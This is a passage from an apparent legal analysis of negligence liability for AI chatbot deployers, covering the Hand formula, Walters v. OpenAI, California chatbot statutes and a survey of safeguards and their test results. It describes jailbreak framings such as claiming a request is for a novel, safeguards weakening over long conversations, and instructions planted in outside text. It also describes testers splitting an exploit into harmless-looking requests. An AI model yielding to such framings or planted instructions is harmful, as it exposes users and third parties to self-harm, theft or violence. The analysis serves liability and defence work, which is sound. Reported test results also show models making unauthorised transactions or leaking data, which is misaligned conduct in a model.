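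Taken literally, Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, even though an attendant aboard a barge cannot prevent every sinking. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand used differs somewhat from the one modern economists attribute to him. The modern version compares the added burden of each precaution with the harm it would avert. It suits chatbot cases better because most deployers already have some safeguards, and the dispute is about whether they should have added another.

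### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a year, and one in a million leads to an injury worth $2 million. Without safeguards, the expected harm is ten injuries a year, or $20 million. A filter would prevent 80 percent of these injuries and cost $1.5 million to run. It would also wrongly refuse 100,000 requests, which adds $0.2 million if each refusal wastes $2 of a user's time.

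The company could then pay employees to review conversations that pass the filter. The review would cost another $2 million and prevent a quarter of the remaining injuries.

| Added precaution | Added burden (B) | Injuries averted each year | Harm averted | Does reasonable care require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $1.7 million | 8 of 10 | $16 million | Yes |
| Human review, ordinary users | $2 million | 0.5 of 2 | $1 million | No |
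| Human review, users at ten times the risk | $2 million | 5 of 20 | $10 million | Yes |

An injured person's lawyer might present the filter and the review together, as costing $3.7 million and averting $17 million of harm. This would make the review look worthwhile, although nearly all the benefit comes from the filter. The company's lawyer can make review look too expensive by considering only the most expensive kind. If employees could prevent most of the same injuries by reading just the accounts that the filter flagged twice, for $100,000 a year, reasonable care would require that cheaper review even for ordinary users. The plaintiff can choose which missing precaution to argue about, so she should look for the cheapest one that would have protected her.

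The filter easily passes the test. It would fail only if each wrongful refusal cost the user more than $145. The cost could be that high if the filter refused nurses asking about overdoses, or suicidal users who needed an answer and got a form message. The human review is a much closer call, because it is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds two injuries per million conversations. A deployer may not know its injury rate that accurately. If experts' estimates range from one to ten injuries per million, the formula cannot determine whether the review is worthwhile.

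A companion app for lonely teenagers may need a precaution that a tax assistant can omit, because its users are at greater risk. The English case *Paris v. Stepney* (1951) applied similar reasoning to a single person. A garage worker with one working eye was blinded when a metal chip flew into it. The House of Lords held that his employer, which knew about his eye, had to consider how much worse an injury would be for him, and it upheld his claim over the lack of goggles. Similarly, if a company knows that a user is suicidal, reviewing that user's conversations costs little and has a much larger expected benefit than reviewing those of other users.

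For a small company, the result can depend on whether it must build the filter or can buy it. A start-up with 100,000 conversations a year would expect one injury every ten years, and the filter would avert only $160,000 of harm annually. If the start-up had to build the filter itself for $1.5 million, it would not be negligent under the test to go without it, even though its users face the same risk as other companies' users. If it could buy the filter from its model's developer for 15 cents a conversation, the burden would fall to about $17,000, and going without the filter would be negligent.

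Jurors seldom see this cost-benefit calculation. California's standard instructions ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A company may also regret showing jurors its own calculations. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and criticised Ford for balancing lives and limbs against corporate profits. A deployer that rejected human review because of a similar calculation could provoke the same anger. Its position would be better if it had counted the harm to everyone, including victims who never used the service, not just the lawsuits it expected to lose.

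In the example, two ordinary users are still injured each year after the company has taken every precaution the test requires. They cannot recover damages for negligence, and the central question about strict liability is whether the company should pay them anyway.

### Industry custom

Companies often defend their precautions by showing that competitors take the same ones. This evidence is useful because it suggests what was practical at the time and protects a company from an expert who has designed an ideal safeguard for the trial. It is not conclusive, for a reason given in another shipping case.

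A trade's ordinary practice is usually reasonable, but courts make the final decision and can require precautions that the trade has not generally adopted. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and the latest one should have sent the tugs to shelter, where four other tows had already gone. The tugs' masters missed it because their personal radios were not working. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held the tugs' owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The legal issue was whether the tugs were seaworthy, but later courts have relied on the opinion in many kinds of negligence cases.

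Radio sets were an easy case because they were cheap and reasonably reliable, and nothing else could have given the masters the same warning. Many AI safeguards do not yet meet all these conditions. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that a reasonable AI modeller would have to know the commonly used techniques but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not well established in practice. A cutting-edge technique can become common within a year, so the jury needs to know what was available on the day of the conversation, not the day of the trial.

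Falling below industry custom hurts a company's case more than meeting it helps. Courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. If most general-purpose chatbots stop discussing methods of self-harm once a user has mentioned wanting to die, a deployer whose chatbot continues will need a good explanation. If none of them stop, the deployer can point to that in its defense, but a jury may still decide that they all should.

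### Policies, warnings and earlier incidents

Some of the best evidence against a company comes from its own records. Suppose its rules require an employee to read every self-harm alert within an hour, but an alert about the sham novelist goes unread for three days. The rule shows that the company thought prompt review was practical and worth paying for. Courts usually let jurors consider such a rule but don't treat it as the legal standard, because a company may set stricter rules for itself than the law requires. If those rules became legally binding, lawyers would advise companies to write less demanding ones.

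Internal warnings raise a similar problem, because a company that tests thoroughly will produce more of them than one that hardly tests. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases will probably seek OpenAI's safety evaluations and the records of its red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to National Law Review. A fair jury would ask what the company did with the results. If testers found 200 weaknesses and engineers fixed the 150 most dangerous before launch, the remaining 50 do not prove carelessness. But a report would badly damage the company's defense if it showed that saying "it's for a novel" defeated the self-harm safeguards nine times out of ten, and the company launched the next morning without a fix.

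Failing to test can also be careless. According to National Law Review, the California plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its tendency to agree with users affected their mental health and safety. To succeed on that allegation, they will have to show what better tests would have found and what a reasonable company would have changed as a result.

Earlier incidents can prove that the company knew, or should have known, that the probability of harm (P) was higher than it had assumed, but only if they resemble the later injury closely enough to have warned of it. Ten complaints that a chatbot had encouraged jealous men to track their former partners would put its deployer on notice of violence, while ten complaints about its rude jokes would not. A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because many victims never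 learn that a chatbot was involved.

A plaintiff who shows that the company had notice must still identify a precaution it should have taken. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026), a federal suit filed on July 14 over the Florida State University shooting, gives an unusually long list, alleging that ChatGPT failed to refuse, interrupt, de-escalate, flag, escalate, restrict, suspend or report the gunman's conversations. The burdens of these precautions differ widely. Refusing to say when a student union is busiest, after a user has asked about mass shootings, places little burden on innocent users, while reporting to the police everyone who asks about mass shootings would place a heavy one on them. If the allegations are true, the plaintiff could lose the argument about reporting and still win the case on refusal.

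### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Most rulings on chatbots have tested only allegations, but in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia trial court considered evidence and ruled for OpenAI. The radio host Mark Walters had sued for defamation over a false accusation that ChatGPT made to Frederick Riehl, a journalist. Riehl had asked it to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages he pasted in. When he supplied only a link, it replied that it could not open documents, but after he tried again it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that this was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

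On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. She held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, could not have taken the output as fact. She also noted that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. These reasons were enough to end the case, but she also considered fault.

In Georgia, a publisher is negligent if it does not use the skill and care of a reasonable publisher in its position. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have followed, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it invented facts. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it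 took," which is strict liability rather than negligence.

That part of the ruling fits the Hand test. A company is not careless merely because it knows its system will sometimes fail, just as a hospital is not careless merely because it knows some operations will go wrong. An injured person has to name a safeguard the company should have added and explain what it would have cost and what it would have prevented. She will normally need her own expert to do this.

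The evidence in *Walters* that OpenAI leads its industry deserves less weight than it received. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, the most careful company in a careless industry can still be negligent. Nobody in *Walters* supported that argument with evidence, and Goldman thinks the suit was too weak to be much of a guide to later ones.

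*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what they read. This argument is persuasive for a journalist who can look up the lawsuit, but much less so for the woman in pattern B, who never saw a warning and had nothing to check. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will always give disclaimers this much weight even for users, because people may come to trust AI systems despite the disclaimers.

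### A professional standard for AI engineers

Goldman's concern about OpenAI would be more serious if custom were the legal standard and not just evidence of it. Custom is roughly the standard for doctors and lawyers. A doctor is negligent only if she departs from her profession's accepted practice, and where the profession is divided, following a respectable minority is enough. Choi calls this "customary care" and suggests it may suit AI development better than ordinary reasonable care.

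Choi argues that jurors cannot identify the reasonable way to do something when experts disagree about it. Software engineers have argued for decades over which methods are safest, with little evidence to settle the matter. AI practices are changing even faster, and early attempts to write them down are vague. Choi cites the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad values such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment." A customary standard would leave room for different approaches and make engineers describe their industry's practices in court. A company would still be liable for practices that were obviously unacceptable.

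Choi also suggests that the disagreement may not last, because commercial AI systems rely on similar methods and the people who build them form a fairly small community. If they come to agree on how to test a chatbot for self-harm risks, a jury can apply the ordinary standard without much difficulty.

The choice between the standards could decide a case like pattern A. Suppose all the large companies let their chatbots discuss methods of self-harm in fiction, even after the user has described his own suicidal thoughts. Under ordinary reasonable care, the sham novelist's expert could argue that the whole industry was too lax. Under customary care, the company would probably win unless the practice was bad enough to shock a layman.

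Deference to doctors rests on institutions that AI engineering lacks. Doctors train for years, need a licence that they can lose, and owe their patients a loyalty that may conflict with their employer's interests. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes a comparable profession for AI engineers, with formal training, licensing and malpractice liability. Licensed engineers would be better placed to refuse an order to launch an unsafe system. Until such a profession exists, a standard based on industry custom would mostly let a few competing companies decide how careful they have to be. Courts do not defer completely even to doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a 32-year-old woman a simple, cheap glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40.

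Courts have been reluctant to treat programmers as professionals. In *Chatlos v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise a tort of "computer malpractice." Choi has shown that a customary care standard is workable, but the case for an ordinary care standard, with custom as evidence, is stronger because the latter already lets a company explain that sensible engineers disagreed.

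### Statutes as standards of care

Legislators can settle some of these arguments in advance. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a jury may treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence if the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. In some other states, a violation is only evidence of negligence.

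Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature has provided otherwise. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand gave no weight to a federal statute that covered radio transmitters for calling for help but not receivers for hearing forecasts.

#### California's chatbot laws

The statute closest to pattern A is California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as chatbots that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts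 to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

A user who harmed himself would have a strong claim against an operator with no protocol. The sham novelist would have a weaker one, because the law requires the operator to maintain a protocol, and getting past it does not prove that it did not exist. He would have to argue that a protocol any user can defeat by mentioning a novel is not one "for preventing" such content. If that fails, he can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the statute says its duties add to those under other laws. The statute does not help the woman in pattern B, since its safety protocol concerns self-harm and not violence against others.

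Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second chatbot statute, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), on September 10, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it is the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Operators must either determine each user's age or apply the main protections for children to everyone. Eichen and Leong explain that regulations California's attorney general has proposed under another law would not let an operator rely solely on the user's stated age when a phone or app store cannot supply the age.

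Some of the duties are exact. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Memory of earlier conversations must also be off by default. Before turning it on for users aged 16 or 17, an operator must have controls against the gradual weakening of safeguards, such as limits on long conversations. These controls are a direct response to primed dialogue.

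Plaintiffs will easily prove that an operator ignored an exact rule, but they will often struggle to prove that the violation caused the harm. For example, if a girl harms herself twenty minutes into her only session of the day, a one-hour limit would not have prevented it.

Other statutory duties still leave the jury to decide what is reasonable. One requires an operator to take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or to injure other people. A plaintiff who relies on this provision must still prove that the operator's measures were unreasonable, using the same evidence about costs, custom and warnings. An adult attacked by a child would also have to contend with the statute's definition of the risks it addresses as risks to children. She could still argue that the words about injuring others were obviously meant to protect people like her.

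Drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier version would have gone further by requiring operators to ensure that their chatbots did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed that duty before the final vote. The deletion is weak evidence that they did not want a general duty, because they may equally have thought that negligence law already imposed one, but OpenAI may still cite it. The final law lets families sue, and a California State Senate press release described that right as covering violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs.

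#### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law whose list of crimes Ramakrishnan cites, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It is a poor basis for negligence per se in any of the four patterns, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The published plans may be more useful to plaintiffs than the statute. If a developer's plan states that it tests every model for misuse before release, but it did not test the model that helped the sham consultant, the jury will probably hear about the discrepancy.

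New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers and will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and their 2026 amendments removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care. So far, legislators have found it easier to require plans, tests and reports than to enact a general standard of safety, and they have left that standard to the courts.

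The European Union's AI Act applies in stages. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

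The Act does not itself entitle an injured person to damages, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove. Claims for damages therefore depend on national law. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, for example, someone who breaks a law intended to protect others is liable for the harm, so a German court would have to decide which of the Act's duties protect individuals rather than only the public in general. An American court would not treat a breach of the Act as negligence per se, but a plaintiff might still use it to show that a precaution was practical, especially if the company was already taking that precaution for its customers in the EU.

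### Judging with hindsight

All these methods ask jurors to judge a decision as it looked before the injury, which people do poorly. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter, in case debris blocked the river and caused a flood. They told another group that the city had decided not to and that a flood had followed. Both groups received the same information about the risk and the same rule, that the city should take the precaution if a flood was more than 10 percent likely. Only 24 percent of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57 percent of the second found the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight did not reduce this difference.

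A jury will read the sham novelist's forty messages knowing how they end. His question about how long the method takes will look like an obvious warning, although a hundred real novelists may have asked the same thing that week. If jurors regularly overestimate how obvious such warnings were, companies will pay for injuries that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. They may respond by refusing anyone who mentions a sensitive subject, which would burden legitimate users, whose interests belong in B.

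Courts limit hindsight bias partly by relying on evidence from before the injury. Hindsight cannot affect a launch review, a test report or a competitor's practice at the time, and the rule that usually excludes evidence of later improvements makes jurors less likely to treat a later fix as proof of earlier negligence. A judge can also decide the case without the jury if the evidence would not let reasonable people find negligence. Companies are biased too. An executive who wants to launch next week has a motive to think the risk is small, and the prospect of a jury judging the decision in hindsight partly corrects for that.

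Chat logs also let experts test for hindsight bias. An expert could mix the novelist's conversation with 999 others on similar subjects from the same month, remove the names, and ask experienced reviewers, who would not know that anyone had been hurt, which ones they would have stopped. If they picked out his conversation and only four others, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was visible only in hindsight. If they also stopped 300 harmless ones, the jury would see how much the extra caution would have disrupted ordinary use.

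## What safeguards exist and how well they work

AI companies now publish test results that can give an injured person some of the evidence needed to show what a missing safeguard would have cost and achieved. Most of these tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so a 10 percent failure rate in a test does not mean that 10 percent of ordinary conversations go wrong. The table lists the main layers of protection in roughly the order they apply to a message.

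| Layer | Patterns it mainly addresses | Main cost | Can a deployer add it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and age checks | A, B | Privacy; people wrongly shut out | Yes |
| Instructions and limits on scope | A, B, D | A few more refusals | Yes |
| Trained refusals | A, B, D | Training; wrongful refusals | Rarely, but it can choose its model |
| Filters on messages and replies | A, B, D | Computing; wrongful refusals | Yes, but not the cheapest kind |
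| Checks on the whole conversation | A, B, D | Keeping sensitive records | Yes, if it keeps the conversation |
| Limits on tools and outside text | C, D | Interruptions; fewer features | Yes |
| Crisis responses | A | Unwanted messages; privacy | Yes |
| Account enforcement | B, D | Staff; wrongful bans | Yes |
| Testing and incident response | All four | Staff; slower launches | Yes, for its own service |

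### Access and age checks

A deployer can restrict who uses its service. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allows only adults to use its consumer app. OpenAI admits teenagers to ChatGPT but applies stricter rules if it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, the company trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with these users. Age predictions will sometimes be wrong, and asking everyone for identity documents would deter people who confide in a chatbot because it feels private.

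An age check doesn't stop someone who falsely claims to be a security consultant, but a company can also check occupations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a public version of the model that blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and a version with fewer blocks that is available to vetted organisations. Few deployers could vet every customer who claims to test building security, but they can still have the chatbot refuse to plan a way into a particular apartment block when the customer offers no proof of that claim.

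### Instructions and limits on scope

The system prompt is probably the cheapest safeguard, and Anthropic has measured how much it helps. It tested Fable 5.1 first without a system prompt, as other businesses would get it, and then with the instructions from Anthropic's own consumer app. Both setups left out the company's filters. In the longer tests, another AI model played a user who tried to steer the conversation towards harm, and a conversation passed only if Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout.

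| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | No instructions | With the app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests answered harmlessly | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm passed | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Long conversations on child safety passed | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Long conversations on elections passed | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

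The instructions greatly improved the conversations about self-harm, but they also led Claude to wrongly refuse about one in 300 sensitive requests. They made no clear difference in conversations about elections. Some of the faults reviewers noticed were fairly mild. For example, Claude sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, but only in replies that also discouraged it. Anthropic added a line about this to its instructions before launch, and it urges businesses that pay to use the model to take comparable precautions. A deployer that offered the model to distressed people without such instructions would have trouble justifying the omission, because a page of instructions takes only a few days to write and test.

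A hotel can also instruct its bot to discuss only hotels. But those instructions are only part of the text that the model continues, so a persistent user may get the bot to ignore them. Ordinary software sets firmer limits. For example, if it blocks the bot's access to the guest list, users can't get the bot to reveal that list.

### Trained refusals

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. A deployer that rents a model mostly has to accept the result, but it can choose among models that differ a great deal. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Such comparisons can exaggerate progress, because OpenAI generated the fixed prompts in its standard jailbreak tests by attacking earlier models, which therefore do badly on them.

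A newer model can also be worse at resisting a particular trick. Anthropic's reviewers found Fable 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Without a system prompt, it did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance. The sham novelist and the sham consultant rely on these weaknesses. A deployer that switches to a new model therefore needs to repeat its own tests, even if the developer's overall scores have improved.

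Companies used to have a good argument that training a model to refuse more would make it much less useful, but that argument has weakened. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in a test that covered 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages.

### Filters on messages and replies

Most filters are AI models themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the best-documented designs. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" that defined harmful and permissible content, used AI to generate many examples from it, and trained one filter for users' messages and another for the model's replies. The reply filter checks each reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

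Anthropic reported that in automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against its model without filters and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later wrote that when it offered rewards for defeating the filters, participants found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many different harmful requests.

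The successor needs much less computing power, adding about 1 percent to the model's computation by Anthropic's estimate. A simple probe examines the model's internal calculations during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger filter, which reads both the user's messages and the replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic and protected well against universal jailbreaks during 1,700 hours of testers' attacks. The hypothetical filter in the Hand test example wrongly refused 1 percent of 10 million requests, which cost users $200,000 in wasted time. At a rate of 0.05 percent, that cost would fall to $10,000.

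That figure is too optimistic for a self-harm filter. Anthropic developed these classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction, which few users have an innocent reason to discuss in detail. Novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives often ask about suicide for innocent reasons.

How well a safeguard works also depends on how much the company chooses to block. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that it had deliberately made overcautious. They triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent. At launch, users who triggered a filter got an answer from an older, less capable model instead of a refusal.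 A plaintiff could propose the same arrangement as a less burdensome precaution than refusing, provided the older model is safe on that subject.

A deployer can install a filter without the developer's help. OpenAI has published two models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that sort content according to a policy the deployer writes. But the probe that keeps computation low in Anthropic's newer system needs access to the main model's internal calculations, which a business that rents the model does not have. For such a business, the extra computation may therefore be closer to the original system's 23.7 percent than to the newer system's 1 percent.

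### Checks on the whole conversation

In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first talks about suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. After publishing this, OpenAI can hardly argue that it did not foresee the problem.

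Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's training never weakened. Suppose each reply has a 99 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance that all forty replies to the sham novelist are safe is then 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67 percent. Real failures are not independent, since a model that has given one unsafe reply may be easier to push into another. But the calculation shows why lawyers should check whether a safety score counts messages or whole conversations. In its simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that were safe, whereas Anthropic reports the share of conversations that were appropriate throughout. Over forty replies, a 99 percent score on OpenAI's measure could be consistent with 67 percent on Anthropic's.

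OpenAI has since trained its models to consider earlier messages when they interpret a later one. It also keeps "safety summaries", short notes about worrying parts of earlier conversations, for a limited time. The summaries help when a user mentions his anger at a former partner on Monday and asks about her building in a new chat on Thursday. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. The company gave no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

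The summaries did not noticeably affect ordinary chats, but they record people's worst moments, and some will be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A deployer that does not want to keep such records can run a filter over the whole current conversation every few messages, or limit the length of conversations. Either measure would have made the sham novelist's forty messages harder to sustain.

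### Limits on tools and outside text

The hotel customer in pattern C needs protection from text written by a stranger. Developers train models to ignore instructions planted in such text, with improving but imperfect results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 selected attacks on OpenAI's models in coding, computer-use and other tool-use tasks. According to OpenAI, Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate of 8.5 percent still leaves a good deal of risk, because a thief can plant the same text in thousands of reviews.

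The deployer can reduce the damage even if the model remains just as easy to fool. It can require the customer to approve each payment and allow the assistant to send data only to addresses on a list. It can also let a separate payment service hold her card details, so that the assistant never has a card number to send to the stranger. These are ordinary software precautions that deployers control.

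OpenAI's tests suggest how much an approval rule can achieve. The company gave its models ambiguous tasks in realistic office software and recorded how often they did something unintended. It then repeated the tests with a written policy on when the models should ask the user for permission.

| Unauthorised transactions | No confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
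| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

A deployer with the older model could get most of the newer model's benefit by adding a one-page policy. But the policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 percent without it and 4.5 percent with it. The tests did not cover planted instructions, which may tell the model to skip approval, so the deployer should also enforce approval in its payment software.

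A public bot's ability to post is also a tool. The deployer in pattern D can hold back posts that contain a street address and limit how often the bot replies to any one group. Relying on refusals alone would be unwise. According to OpenAI, an updated version of GPT-5 in October 2025 gave acceptable answers in 91 percent of difficult cases involving personal data but only 71 percent of those involving threatening harassment.

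### Crisis responses

When a user seems suicidal, a chatbot can respond sympathetically, refuse to discuss methods and give the number of a crisis line. Any deployer can add the number on its own, but recognising distress and continuing to respond well are harder.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 people, so the first response has to be automatic. Between the GPT-5 version of August 15, 2025 and the one launched on October 3, OpenAI found that the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 93 percent in difficult mental health conversations and from 51 to 98 percent in conversations about unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In suicide-related conversations, the share rose from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder, which also said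 OpenAI reported over 95 percent reliability in longer conversations.

These are impressive gains for seven weeks, but OpenAI used AI models to grade the answers against its own policies. Human experts who reviewed 677 mental health responses found a smaller improvement, judging that the new GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o.

Companies can also involve other people. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if its systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm (OpenAI, 2025). Notifying parents could save a life, but it could also make things worse for a child whose parents are causing the distress. Companies therefore have a better case for notifying parents after human review than for doing so automatically.

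### Account enforcement

Suspending an account matters most in patterns B and D, where the user threatens someone else. OpenAI aims to cut off a banned user immediately, close the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. It also hears appeals. Such a ban can fail, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows. Banned users who return are harder to detect on a service that requires only an email address than on one that verifies phone numbers or payment cards, though those checks also shut out some legitimate users.

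Restricting what a chatbot will do for a suspicious user is a useful alternative to a ban. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Under such a system, the sham consultant could still translate recipes but would get no help with locks or floor plans. Someone flagged by mistake would lose much less than under a ban, so a company can justify restrictions on weaker evidence. If a deployer's software sends all its customers' messages through one business account, the developer may be unable to tell those customers apart, in which case only the deployer can restrict them individually.

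### Testing and incident response

Before launch, companies pay testers to attack their systems. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software vulnerabilities. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. But in four sessions they produced a working attack by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model for the critical steps. No filter can block every harmless request that forms part of a harmful plan, and a company whose chatbot answered only such requests would have a strong defence to a negligence claim.

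A deployer can test its own service for much less money. To prepare for users who pretend to be novelists, it could ask ten staff members to spend a day inventing excuses for asking about self-harm. The tests should include long conversations, because a chatbot that responds safely to the first message may still fail at the thirtieth.

Tests before launch will miss some problems. Staff using an OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored the model under monitoring. It could do this easily because few people were using the model. The deployer in pattern D could likewise release its bot to a few hundred accounts first and have someone on duty who can switch it off.

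Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests how quickly a large company can respond to a jailbreak. One discovered after the June 9 launch led to US export controls, and the company interrupted the release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by July 1 with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only one known technique and may not hold for new ones. Still, a deployer that left a well-publicised jailbreak working for six months would look slow by comparison.

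Companies cannot fix every weakness at once, so they need a way to rank them. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks based on how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires and how easily someone could find the technique. These criteria are also useful outside cybersecurity. Saying "It's for a novel" adds little to a user's technical abilities, but anyone can think of it, so a service that discusses self-harm should address it early.

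### What the measurements mean for reasonable care

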